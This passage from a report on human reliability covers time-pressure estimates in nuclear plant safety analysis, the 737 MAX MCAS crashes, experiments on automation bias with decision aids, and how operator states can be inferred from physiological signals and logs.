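The last two levels also require more than 30 minutes for the diagnosis. Read literally, this threshold means one extra minute can cut the estimated failure probability tenfold. Whaley and colleagues warn against false precision and tell analysts to use the nominal level when the estimate is between 25 and 30 minutes. Analysts first set aside enough time for the action and leave the rest for the diagnosis. Analysts cannot claim any benefit from having plenty of time unless someone has estimated how long the diagnosis takes.

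SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA can give very different failure probabilities. SPAR-H originally defined "barely adequate" time for diagnosis as about two-thirds of the average time needed, which gives a failure probability of 10%. With the spread in crews' times that the NRC suggests for control-room work, more than 90% of crews would miss a deadline set at two-thirds of the median. Crews may speed up when they know time is short, which would support SPAR-H's lower figure, but the estimate then depends on how much they can speed up without making mistakes. The NRC has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and degraded equipment, according to Hunter, Pan and colleagues.

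The comparison also helps decide whether a plant may rely on its operators as a backup. A hidden design defect shared across a digital protection system can disable several channels at once, a problem covered in the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity to Address Common-Cause* (2024). To get credit for a manual action in that situation, the plant's owner must show that the time available exceeds the time required and that operators can perform the action reliably. NRC guidance has called for closer review when the margin is under about 30 minutes. When the NRC sought comments on its criteria in 2009, some commenters asked for more guidance on uncertainty in the two times, and the staff changed the draft. The criteria are now part of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports for Nuclear* plants. Replacing an automatic action with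 a manual one can also trigger an NRC human-factors review if the change could affect safety.

Actions needed in the first few minutes are usually better left to machines. If operators have two minutes and the typical crew takes one, about 0.7% of crews would be late, assuming the spread in crew times that the NRC suggests. If the typical crew takes 90 seconds, about 15% would be late, so underestimating the typical time by half a minute means underestimating the share of late crews more than twentyfold. The same error hardly matters when crews have an hour. A crew with two minutes also has little chance to notice and correct a mistake. These are good reasons for shutting a reactor down automatically, and German rules have long required designs in which operators don't need to take any protective action for the first 30 minutes.

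### Where the time estimates come from

Few crews have ever faced the emergencies that analysts worry about most, so estimates of the time required often come from simulator sessions and interviews. The NRC suggests asking what share of crews would finish by a given time. In its example, connecting a portable generator takes 30 minutes, or 40 with less experienced staff. If half of crews would finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40, the analyst can use those times as the median and 95th percentile to draw the distribution of completion times.

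The whole curve then depends on two judgements. The probability that a crew acts too late may depend mostly on the slowest crews, whom experts have seen least. An instructor who has watched 50 crews perform a task has seen only two or three from the slowest 5%. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, which crews in real operations usually don't.

Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a workshop on how to estimate time available and time required. Four specialists from the NRC and two from industry took part, under rules intended to limit groupthink and conflicts of interest. The participants discussed good practice and pitfalls for two and a half hours but did not estimate any times, so the workshop could not show how accurate such estimates are. Careful procedure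 can keep one confident person from dominating the discussion, but it cannot replace missing observations.

### The 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers also have to make assumptions about how people will respond to a failure. Boeing's assumptions for the 737 MAX were wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. A system called MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, that sensor gave a false reading. Although MCAS acted without the pilots' approval and so was not a decision aid, Boeing was counting on them to catch its errors.

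After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, which led Boeing to classify the failure as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Congressional investigators later reported that Boeing had assumed a four-second response, and that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

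Boeing tested pilots' responses but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop. The pilots on the accident flights also had a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also had a master caution alert. On each flight, a single faulty sensor reading caused all of this, and several of the alerts pointed to other procedures.

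On the Ethiopian flight, the slow part of the response came after detection. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds later. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. The crew then discussed the switches that disconnect the electric trim and apparently used them, which was part of the correct procedure. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim seems to have been reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

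On the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. Boeing's defenders can cite this flight, but the crew used the switches only after several MCAS movements, and worked through three checklists. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and what crews experienced.

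In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB said that Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and that other manufacturers should do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It said the FAA should alert foreign regulators, develop ways to validate such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules and guidance. The FAA should also set standards for tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then require those tools on large airliners. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft system.

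The proposed diagnostic tools could shorten the slowest part of the response. But a tool that relied on the same faulty sensor could give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, leaving the crew in the situation described in the third row of the invented example. Manufacturers should therefore test these tools with faulty inputs as well as with aircraft failures.

### Real pressure and felt pressure

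Operators can be short of time without knowing it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators felt little urgency while their alarm software was down, although they were running out of time to prevent a blackout. Conversely, a plant crew with 40 minutes available may feel rushed and skip a check because a dozen alarms are sounding.

Whaley and colleagues count the actual time margin under available time and the feeling of pressure under stress. The NRC explains that IDHEAS-ECA likewise treats "time pressure and stress" separately from available time. A little stress can sharpen attention, but a lot harms performance. A crew who feel rushed may finish sooner and make more mistakes, so a test that recorded only completion times would show only the improvement in speed.

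An aid can correct a false sense of urgency by showing how long the crew have. The estimate should be cautious, because a display that shows 20 minutes when the deadline could come after 14 would make the crew feel less urgency than they should.

### Buying time

Some aids would do more good by postponing the deadline than by speeding up the final choice. In the earlier example, the crew has 20 minutes and a wrong diagnosis on the screen. If they can first take a three-minute holding action that moves the deadline back by ten minutes, they need 21 minutes on average and have 30, so about 4% of responses are late instead of 34%.

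This works only if the holding action is safe whichever diagnosis is correct and the crew can undo it. The NRC's conditions for assuming that operators will recover from a mistake are a useful check. They require a way to correct the mistake, a cue that something is wrong, a person responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time to act on it. A controller can stop an aircraft's climb below the conflicting traffic and decide on its route afterwards. A chemical-plant operator may be able to reduce the feed to a reactor while looking for the cause of a rising temperature, instead of shutting the unit down at once.

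If no safe holding action exists, delay only reduces the safety margin. A crew whose engine fails just below the take-off decision speed cannot pause to think, and an aid that suggested gathering more information would be dangerous. Holding actions also work only for a limited time, since an aircraft burns fuel while it circles and its crew investigate a fault.

The holding action also has to last long enough for the crew to diagnose the fault. On the fatal Lion Air flight, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but it could act again five seconds after each correction. Earlier, they had extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive because it worked only with the flaps up. The nose-down movements resumed after they retracted the flaps. An aid that advised them to leave the flaps extended might have given them more time, even if it could not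 identify the fault.

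## How time pressure and uncertainty change reliance on advice

Advice to leave the flaps extended would have given the Lion Air crew more time only if they had followed it. If the advice had been wrong, they would have needed to notice and reject it, perhaps within seconds. Time pressure could plausibly make people more likely to follow an aid or to ignore it.

Time pressure can make people rely on an aid more or less. A controller with a minute to spare can compare a recommended turn with the positions of nearby aircraft, but with ten seconds left, accepting the recommendation is faster than checking it. Reading advice also takes time, however, so a controller who already has a plan can save a few seconds by not looking at the aid.

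### How to tell which is happening

The two predictions imply different results in an experiment that shortens the deadline.

| As the deadline gets shorter | If people skip the checking | If people skip the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Drops more with the aid than without it | Is about the same with and without the aid |
| Agreement with correct advice | Holds up better than unaided accuracy | Falls as far as unaided accuracy |
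| Agreement with wrong advice | Rises well above the unaided error rate | Stays close to the unaided error rate |

The unaided comparison matters because people often agree with an aid without having used it. Suppose someone has to answer yes or no. In a fraction r of cases they simply adopt the aid's answer, and in the rest they judge for themselves with accuracy a. Then

agreement with correct advice = r + (1 − r)a

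agreement with wrong advice = r + (1 − r)(1 − a).

Suppose operators choosing between two options follow the aid without using their own judgment in 20% of cases (r), and time pressure cuts the accuracy of their own judgment (a) from 90% to 70%. Their agreement with correct advice falls from 92% to 76%, and their agreement with wrong advice rises from 28% to 44%. Their reliance on the aid has not changed, though the first shift may look as if they had started to ignore it and the second as if they had started to defer to it. Adding the two agreement rates and subtracting 100% gives r, which is 20% both times.

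This calculation assumes that people are equally accurate on the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. They are often less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, because a blurred image or an ambiguous reading is hard for both the person and the aid. An experimenter therefore needs a group working without the aid, and enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it.

Relying more on an aid under time pressure improves results if haste makes a person less accurate than the aid. It does harm when people follow wrong advice that they had the means to reject.

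### The first experiments on automation bias

Researchers on automation bias first studied whether decision aids cause new errors, and only later how time pressure affects those errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described trials by Skitka and her colleagues in which virtually all the experienced pilots shut down an engine because of a false message on the cockpit alerting display. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Questionnaires are evidently no substitute for watching pilots use an aid. In an experiment by other researchers,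 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how much of this comes from the aid and how much from ordinary inattention. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. If a gauge went into the red and nobody responded, it returned to normal after ten seconds, so the students had to notice it within that time.

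Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

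These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at between 81% and 82% when it was actually 94%. Doubting an aid in general therefore does not seem to make people check it on a particular occasion. The joystick task needed constant attention, which may explain why they stopped watching the gauges, but they did no better at that task than students without the aid and did not find the work any easier.

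Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On these figures, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on roughly a fifth of events, assuming that students kept using it in the same way and that all errors were equally serious. The second assumption does not hold in a cockpit, where missing a radio call is less serious than shutting down a healthy engine.

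### Ice on the aircraft

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied a task in which pilots have little time and often do not know what is wrong. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft hard to control, but they can require opposite responses. The pilots' aid was a smart icing system, a concept that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as turning the whole aircraft into an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice affects its performance and control.

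Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which they encountered icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing but left the response to them, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. The experiment also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with the icing condition, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

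Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

A pilot with a status display still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the reported icing does not match how the aircraft is handling. A command lets the pilot skip that step, which saves time when the command is right. In unfamiliar icing, pilots have less knowledge to check the aid against, so wrong advice is most harmful when they most want advice. The experiment, which used professionals, is strong evidence about displays. It is weaker evidence about deadlines because it mainly compared displays, not longer and shorter response times.

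### Experiments that shortened the time

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife. Participants used the mouse to uncover a small part of the image at a time, so the researchers could see how much they had searched. For half of the bags, an aid first indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

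Accuracy was 90.4% with a ten-second limit and 83.7% with a five-second limit. It was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. The time limit did not measurably change the effect of the aid, so the experiment supports neither prediction. At both time limits, people with the aid searched less of the bags that contained no threat.

Most people's own judgement was more useful than the aid when they had ten seconds, but not when they had five. Rieger and colleagues measured how well people and the aid could tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of any general tendency to raise the alarm. The aid scored 2.59, while people scored 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. The researchers suggest that participants were sensible not to depend on the aid much. That is true of the ten-second group, but the five-second group would probably have done better by depending on it more, though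 nobody had told them how reliable it was.

Time pressure mainly caused people to miss weapons. This may be partly because the experiment counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat". At a real checkpoint, an undecided screener could hold the bag back. Designers of aids for urgent decisions also have to decide what happens if the person does not answer in time, since an automatic default can enter a wrong answer while the person is still deciding.

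Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and various co-authors found the opposite, with people relying more on an aid under time pressure. Those experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have left people no choice but to rely on it. When the aid was highly reliable, following it could offset the harm of rushing.

Rieger and Manzey saw a similar benefit in a medical search task, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). People without an aid did worse under time pressure, but a highly reliable aid made up for much of the loss. People with both the aid and a tight time limit searched less of each image. They still did worse than the aid alone would have, so they must have rejected some of its correct advice.

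Hua and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 129 members of the public for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether both photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's answer raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with a larger gain after a two-second view than after a ten-second one. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs, a relative increase of about 20%. Hua and colleagues treat this as greater reliance under pressure, but also note that people had more wrong answers to change. Based on their figures, first answers were wrong 37% of the time after two seconds and 32% after ten, a relative increase of about 15%. Having more errors to correct could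 therefore explain most of the apparent increase in reliance.

When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate at every viewing time. Their accuracy on those pairs fell 44% from its starting level after a two-second view and 31% after ten seconds. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the result does not establish that time pressure made wrong answers more harmful. A first version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, also produced no significant effect.

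The two predictions assume that people lack the time to check or consult the aid. Here, participants had time to consult it because they could take as long as they liked to answer, but they could not check it because the photographs had disappeared. The shorter view made their first answers less accurate, although their confidence was similar at all three viewing times. A short look at the evidence can therefore lead people to change more of their answers after seeing the advice, even if they are in no hurry when it arrives. At every viewing time, people who had only guessed were far more likely to switch to the system's answer than people who felt certain.

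### From volunteers to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from people who had learned the task that day and faced no consequences for mistakes. They made dozens of similar decisions in a row, and the aid failed often enough for them to learn that it could. An airline pilot may go years without seeing an aid fail, then have to recognise a failure during an emergency.

Professionals also have more to check the advice against. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, an overview of research on time-critical teamwork, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue that pressure makes people depend on rules of thumb and on whatever is most noticeable, but that experts' rules of thumb are often good. Pressure might therefore push a novice towards the aid and an experienced controller towards a familiar solution, even if both have equally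 little time.

Experience does not always help. Hua and colleagues note that people who compare faces for a living are often no better at it than beginners, although highly trained examiners are better. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false message knew enough to reject it, as their questionnaire answers showed.

Wrong advice can leave professionals, as well as novices, worse off than no advice, as the icing experiment showed with pilots. But the size of the effect in novices can't be applied to professionals, and neither can the influence of time pressure, which was hard to establish even in the novice experiments. An error rate from students sorting X-rays is therefore not a reliable estimate for an airline's or plant operator's staff.

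### Pilots choosing where to land

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator to divert to another airport when they could not reach their destination. A tablet showed them the nearby airports and details such as weather, runway length and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also saw up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. A third group had no recommendations but saw coloured hints about possible problems at each airport, before and during the emergency, so that they could prepare a plan. The last eight had the hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning.

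In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The tool recommended Hanover, which was close and had good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights were also diverting to Hanover, and it was filling up. The tool did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only the information in the table.

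One of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without considering traffic. Six of the eight with only recommendations did so, as did four of those with only hints and three of those with both. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with the plain table. With eight pilots in each group, the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. If a pilot asked, the airline listed Hanover among its preferred airports, which gave pilots in every group the same reason to choose it, independent of the tool.

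Two pilots in the group that received only recommendations did consider the traffic. Both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first.

The pilots were under no time pressure in this scenario, so haste cannot explain why so many of them followed a poor recommendation. In the urgent scenario, a suspected heart attack over open sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, pilots tended to consider only the first airport on the list. All but one of the 32 chose Casablanca, which was the nearest airport and the one the tool recommended when it made recommendations. A poor recommendation at the top of that list might have done more harm than the one for Hanover, but no scenario combined urgency with a poor recommendation.

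Recommendations did not reliably save time either. After a moderately urgent engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pilots with hints were 99 seconds faster, and those with both were 119 seconds faster. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone gave no measurable advantage over the plain table. According to Zhang and colleagues, pilots who had not prepared a plan had to verify the recommendation, which used up the time it might have saved.

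Neither prediction quite fits these pilots. Under pressure, they still used the tool, but they considered fewer options and then checked the one at the top. The order in which an aid lists its options may therefore affect a hurried decision even if the aid recommends nothing.

Each pilot in the simulator decided alone, but airliners have two pilots. The second pilot may catch a mistake, but may also be looking at the same recommendation. Researchers have found automation bias in two-person crews too.

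### AI support in a chemical control room

One fault in a chemical plant can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, more than an operator can investigate one by one. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid for such situations with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The aid looked for the fault and recommended a short procedure, sometimes with an exact setting. In one scenario, too little nitrogen was flowing into a tank, and the operator had to correct this before the pressure fell too far. A comparison group worked without the aid.

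Abbas and colleagues report that the aid improved performance and reduced workload. They say in their abstract that it also increased situation awareness, but warn in their introduction that it may reduce situation awareness and that operators may rely on it too much.

Whether an aid appears to reduce awareness may depend on how researchers measure it. In experiments with a simulated plant, people rated their own awareness about the same after each scenario with or without the aid. But those with the aid did worse when they answered questions about the state of the plant while working. An operator can feel well informed after following a good recommendation and still know less about the plant. This matters little if the recommendation fixes the fault, but it leaves the operator less prepared for the next one.

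The aid made people faster in two of the three scenarios. It made no clear difference in the third, where its first recommendation did not solve the problem and its next instruction was to call a supervisor. Most participants were students, many of them in chemical engineering, so the results apply better to trainees than to experienced plant operators.

An experiment with nuclear procedures had a similar result. According to Abbas and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students an aid for identifying the right procedure in an abnormal situation, and it reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Such comparisons show how much an aid helps when its advice is right. They show how safely people use it only if the aid also gives wrong advice and the researchers report those cases separately. An aid that saves a quarter of the decision time can still do more harm than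 good if operators lose the habit of checking whether its diagnosis fits the readings.

### Remedies and their cost in time

#### Showing the aid's confidence

A confidence display shows how likely the aid's answer is to be right in a given case. Operators can read it quickly and use it to decide what to check when they don't have time to check everything. For example, an aid might give 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and mark 140 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. An operator who checks only those 140 does about a seventh of the checking and can still catch most of the errors.

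The aid reports high confidence in its other ten errors, and this operator will accept them all. Zhang and colleagues consider confidence displays more promising than explanations, and cite four earlier studies in which the displays helped people judge when to rely on an aid. They warn that the benefit depends on the aid's confidence matching how often it is right, which is hard to achieve. This is especially hard for rare emergencies, because there are few past cases to compare them with.

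Telling people only the aid's average accuracy is less helpful. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They switched to its answer on about 16% of the pairs it got right and 18% of the pairs it got wrong, so they showed little sign of being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

#### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation takes longer to read than a confidence figure, and the operator then has to decide whether it is convincing. Zhang and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Explanations often led people, including experts, to trust the aid blindly. One group of researchers found that explanations could reduce overreliance under certain conditions, but others doubt those conditions are common in practice.

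In the diversion study, only three pilots asked why the tool recommended a particular airport, whereas 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the fuel remaining on arrival included the final reserve. A pilot can use a short factual answer to a question like this much faster than an account of how the tool weighted its criteria.

The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the tool used only the information in the table, but this did not protect those who chose Hanover. A note beside the recommendation saying that it did not account for diverted traffic might have worked better, because pilots would have seen the missing fact when they needed it. But the designer would have to know in advance which omission would matter.

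#### Describing the situation instead of giving a command

A status display leaves the operator to choose the response, which takes longer than obeying a command. This gave some protection in the icing experiment, where wrong status information did less damage than wrong commands but was still worse than having no aid.

A display can influence a decision even when it gives no recommendation. The diversion tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who saw the plain table mostly dismissed the wetness as unimportant. Many who saw the red marks also thought the runways were fine, but found the marks hard to ignore. One said the colour was part of why he considered Hanover. Designers should test how a warning colour affects decisions as carefully as they test a recommendation.

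#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designers hide the advice until the person has made a decision, and others make the person wait for it. Zhang and colleagues report that such measures reduce overreliance, but that people dislike them and get no help from the aid while deciding. These remedies also take the most time, because the person has to make the whole decision unaided and then compare it with the aid's.

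Several pilots in the diversion study suggested this arrangement themselves. One compared it with good practice between a captain and a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer is likely to agree, so the captain should ask for the first officer's view before giving their own.

In the face-matching experiment, wrong advice made participants less accurate even though they had all committed to an answer before seeing the system's, so deciding first does not by itself protect people from wrong advice. Participants could not look at the photographs again and had only their memory and the system's stated accuracy to judge its answer by. A controller can look back at the radar screen, and so might be better able to keep to a correct first judgement if there is still time to look.

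Neerincx and colleagues propose software that prompts people to question its output and consider alternatives, which they think could be especially valuable under time pressure. They offer this as a guideline for planning and did not test it in an experiment. The prompts would have to come earlier than the last few seconds before a decision is due, by a wide margin.

#### Preparing before the emergency

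The hints in the diversion study let pilots start planning before anything went wrong. Many of those with both hints and recommendations had already chosen Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly. When the passenger had a suspected heart attack, they used the recommendation to confirm their plan, and decided about 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone. Saving that much time would be worthwhile in such an emergency, but this difference also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

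Preparation takes some of the pilots' attention during normal flight, when they usually have some to spare, and it becomes less useful as the situation changes. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they chose an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess their options. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport convenient for Hamburg, but most of them had prepared by looking for somewhere to land quickly.

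## What operator state signals can show

Operator state signals are measurements of a person's body or behaviour. Developers try to use them to work out how busy, tired or distracted a user is, so that an aid could give its advice at better moments. For example, pilots can prepare for a diversion during a quiet cruise, but not while they are securing a failed engine. A camera can record closed eyelids and a wristband can record a fast pulse, but software has to infer drowsiness or stress from these readings, and several states can produce the same reading.

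### Seven states and their signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Heart monitors record heart rate and how much the interval between beats varies. Skin conductance rises with sweating. Eye trackers follow the gaze, pupils and eyelids, and computer logs record which controls a person used and when.

| State | Meaning | Signals | What else produces them |
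|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much of a person's capacity the task takes up | Heart activity, EEG, pupil size, number of control inputs | Talking, moving, a change in lighting |
| Fatigue | Reduced ability after lost sleep, long hours or hard work | Eyelid closure, heart activity, slower responses, flatter voice | Illness, boredom, medication |
| Drowsiness | Being close to sleep | Long blinks, slow EEG rhythms, few control inputs | Drooping eyelids, glare, looking down at a chart |
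| Stress | A reaction to threat or to demands that feel too great | Skin conductance, heart rate, voice pitch | Heat, exertion, excitement |
| Attention | What the person is concentrating on | Direction and length of gaze | Looking at a display while thinking of something else |
| Situation awareness | Perceiving the facts, understanding them and projecting what comes next | Eye movements, EEG, displays opened | Looking in the right places but drawing the wrong conclusion |
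| Incapacitation | A loss of fitness likely to endanger safety | No pulse, no control inputs, or inputs that make no sense | A loose sensor, a quiet flight, a typing error |

Fatigue and drowsiness need different remedies. A well-rested pilot who gets drowsy on a dull flight may wake up by talking to a colleague. Talking won't make up for the sleep a controller has lost over a run of night shifts, and that controller may still decide badly when wide awake in an emergency. Workload and stress don't always go together either. An experienced controller may handle twenty aircraft calmly while a trainee panics with three.

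Situation awareness is especially hard to infer because it depends on whether a person's beliefs match the facts. A controller who has misjudged what two converging aircraft will do may have the same pulse and eye movements as one who has judged it correctly.

The sensors also have practical problems. *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, a study for EASA (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), explains that talking or shifting in the seat can disturb chest electrodes. This is a problem for controllers, who talk for much of their shift. A wristband must be neither too tight nor too loose. Cameras need suitable light and a face turned towards them, and sunglasses can spoil eye tracking. Electromagnetic fields interfere with EEG.

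### From a sensor reading to an alarm

Software that uses a camera to monitor a controller for drowsiness during a night shift needs a baseline recording of that controller when alert, because people differ in how often they blink and how far their eyelids droop. If the controller is already tired during the baseline recording, the later decline in alertness will look smaller than it is. For heart rate, Roelen and colleagues describe a baseline of about five minutes sitting still, which pilots could record when they report for duty. Calibrating an eye tracker takes from a few seconds to an hour.

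A single image is weak evidence because everyone blinks, so the software uses a time window, such as the last 60 seconds. It reduces the window to a few numbers, called features, such as the share of time the eyes were closed and the length of the longest blink. A classifier then estimates the operator's state from these features. The classifier can be a fixed rule or a model trained on earlier recordings. Many classifiers also give a confidence score, such as 0.8 for "drowsy". The designer chooses the decision threshold, which is the score at which the alarm sounds.

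Averaging eye closure over a time window delays the alarm. Suppose a controller's eyes are normally closed 5% of the time, and the alarm sounds once they have been closed for 30% of the last 60 seconds. If the controller suddenly falls asleep, the alarm sounds after about 16 seconds, or up to 26 if the software updates only every ten seconds. A ten-second window would cut the 16 seconds to under three, but then rubbing tired eyes for three seconds would also set off the alarm.

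This half-minute delay hardly matters when detecting fatigue that has built up overnight, but a controller with ten seconds to judge a recommendation would get the alarm after the deadline. Measures of heart rate variability are usually slower still, because a reliable estimate takes minutes.

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then reacts later and misses more cases. Roelen and colleagues say that a pilot may have to be "sleeping (or dead) for several minutes" before an algorithm can reliably report it.

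### New people, days and tasks

Models that estimate workload from body signals often lose accuracy with people who were not in their training data. One person's resting pulse may be as fast as another's under heavy load. Accuracy can also fall from one day to the next, because a sensor rarely sits in exactly the same place twice. It can fall in a different task too, because more radio calls change pulse and breathing regardless of workload.

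The way researchers divide their data can hide this loss. Suppose ten people each do a task ten times, and five of them are good at it. If data from all ten people appear in both the training and test sets, a model can recognise the five good performers by their resting pulse and score well without detecting any change in their awareness. Testing the model on people who weren't in the training set would reveal the problem.

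In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested their models on people who had also supplied training data. The 31 volunteers, seven of whom had flown aircraft, spent 24 minutes on a simplified cockpit simulation while wearing six kinds of sensor. They watched dials, managed fuel, answered radio calls and took over when an autopilot failed. About every two minutes, the screen went blank and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

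The researchers compared each trial's signals with a two-minute baseline from before the experiment and a 30-second baseline from before the trial. They divided the resulting 300 observations into five parts, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Every volunteer appeared in every part.

Q² measures how accurate the predictions were, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The basic model scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for overall situation awareness. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised comprehension to 0.29 and the overall score to 0.41. EEG and eye tracking alone gave 0.48 overall, so an operator might not need to wear all six sensors.

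The basic model's average error for overall awareness was 0.61 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell-shaped curve, guessing the average score every time would give an error of about 0.8, so using the sensor data reduced the error by roughly a quarter.

Models trained on randomly shuffled scores did much worse, which is good evidence that the signals carried some information. But shuffling also breaks the link between each volunteer and their usual score, so the real models may have done better partly by identifying individuals. The researchers tested candidate models on left-out volunteers when choosing between them, but the published accuracy comes from the mixed data.

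They also averaged each score with those from the trials before and after it. Scores in the test data therefore shared some answers with scores in the training data, which may have made the predictions look better. Each averaged score also covers about six minutes of work, so it cannot show whether someone lost track of an aircraft in the past ten seconds.

Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for real-time operations and that models may need tuning to each person. Their volunteers did one task in one session, so the experiment could not measure how much accuracy drops on another day or with another task.

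#### Predictions from operator logs

Logs are less intrusive than electrodes and cameras. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used logs to predict whether people would respond correctly to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant like the one Abbas and colleagues used. They analysed data from 87 of their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in three fault scenarios.

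The paper's best model was right 89.5% of the time and detected 77.8% of the failures, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The paper does not report keeping each person's results in a single set, so the same people may have appeared in both.

Much of this accuracy came from giving the model the fault each person faced as an input. Participants nearly always succeeded in the easiest scenario and usually failed in the hardest. Going by the success rates in the paper, a rule that predicted failure only in the hardest scenario would be right about 82% of the time. It would catch about 78% of the failures, as many as the model, though with more false alarms. Operators in a real control room often don't know at first which fault they have.

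The model also used logs from the whole scenario, and its most informative input was the total number of alarms. In the hardest scenario, failure meant setting off a very-high-temperature alarm in the reactor, which itself added to that total. The study helps identify behaviour that accompanies failure, but a warning system would have to work from the first minutes of the log. The time people took to switch to manual control is available early, but it had no predictive value.

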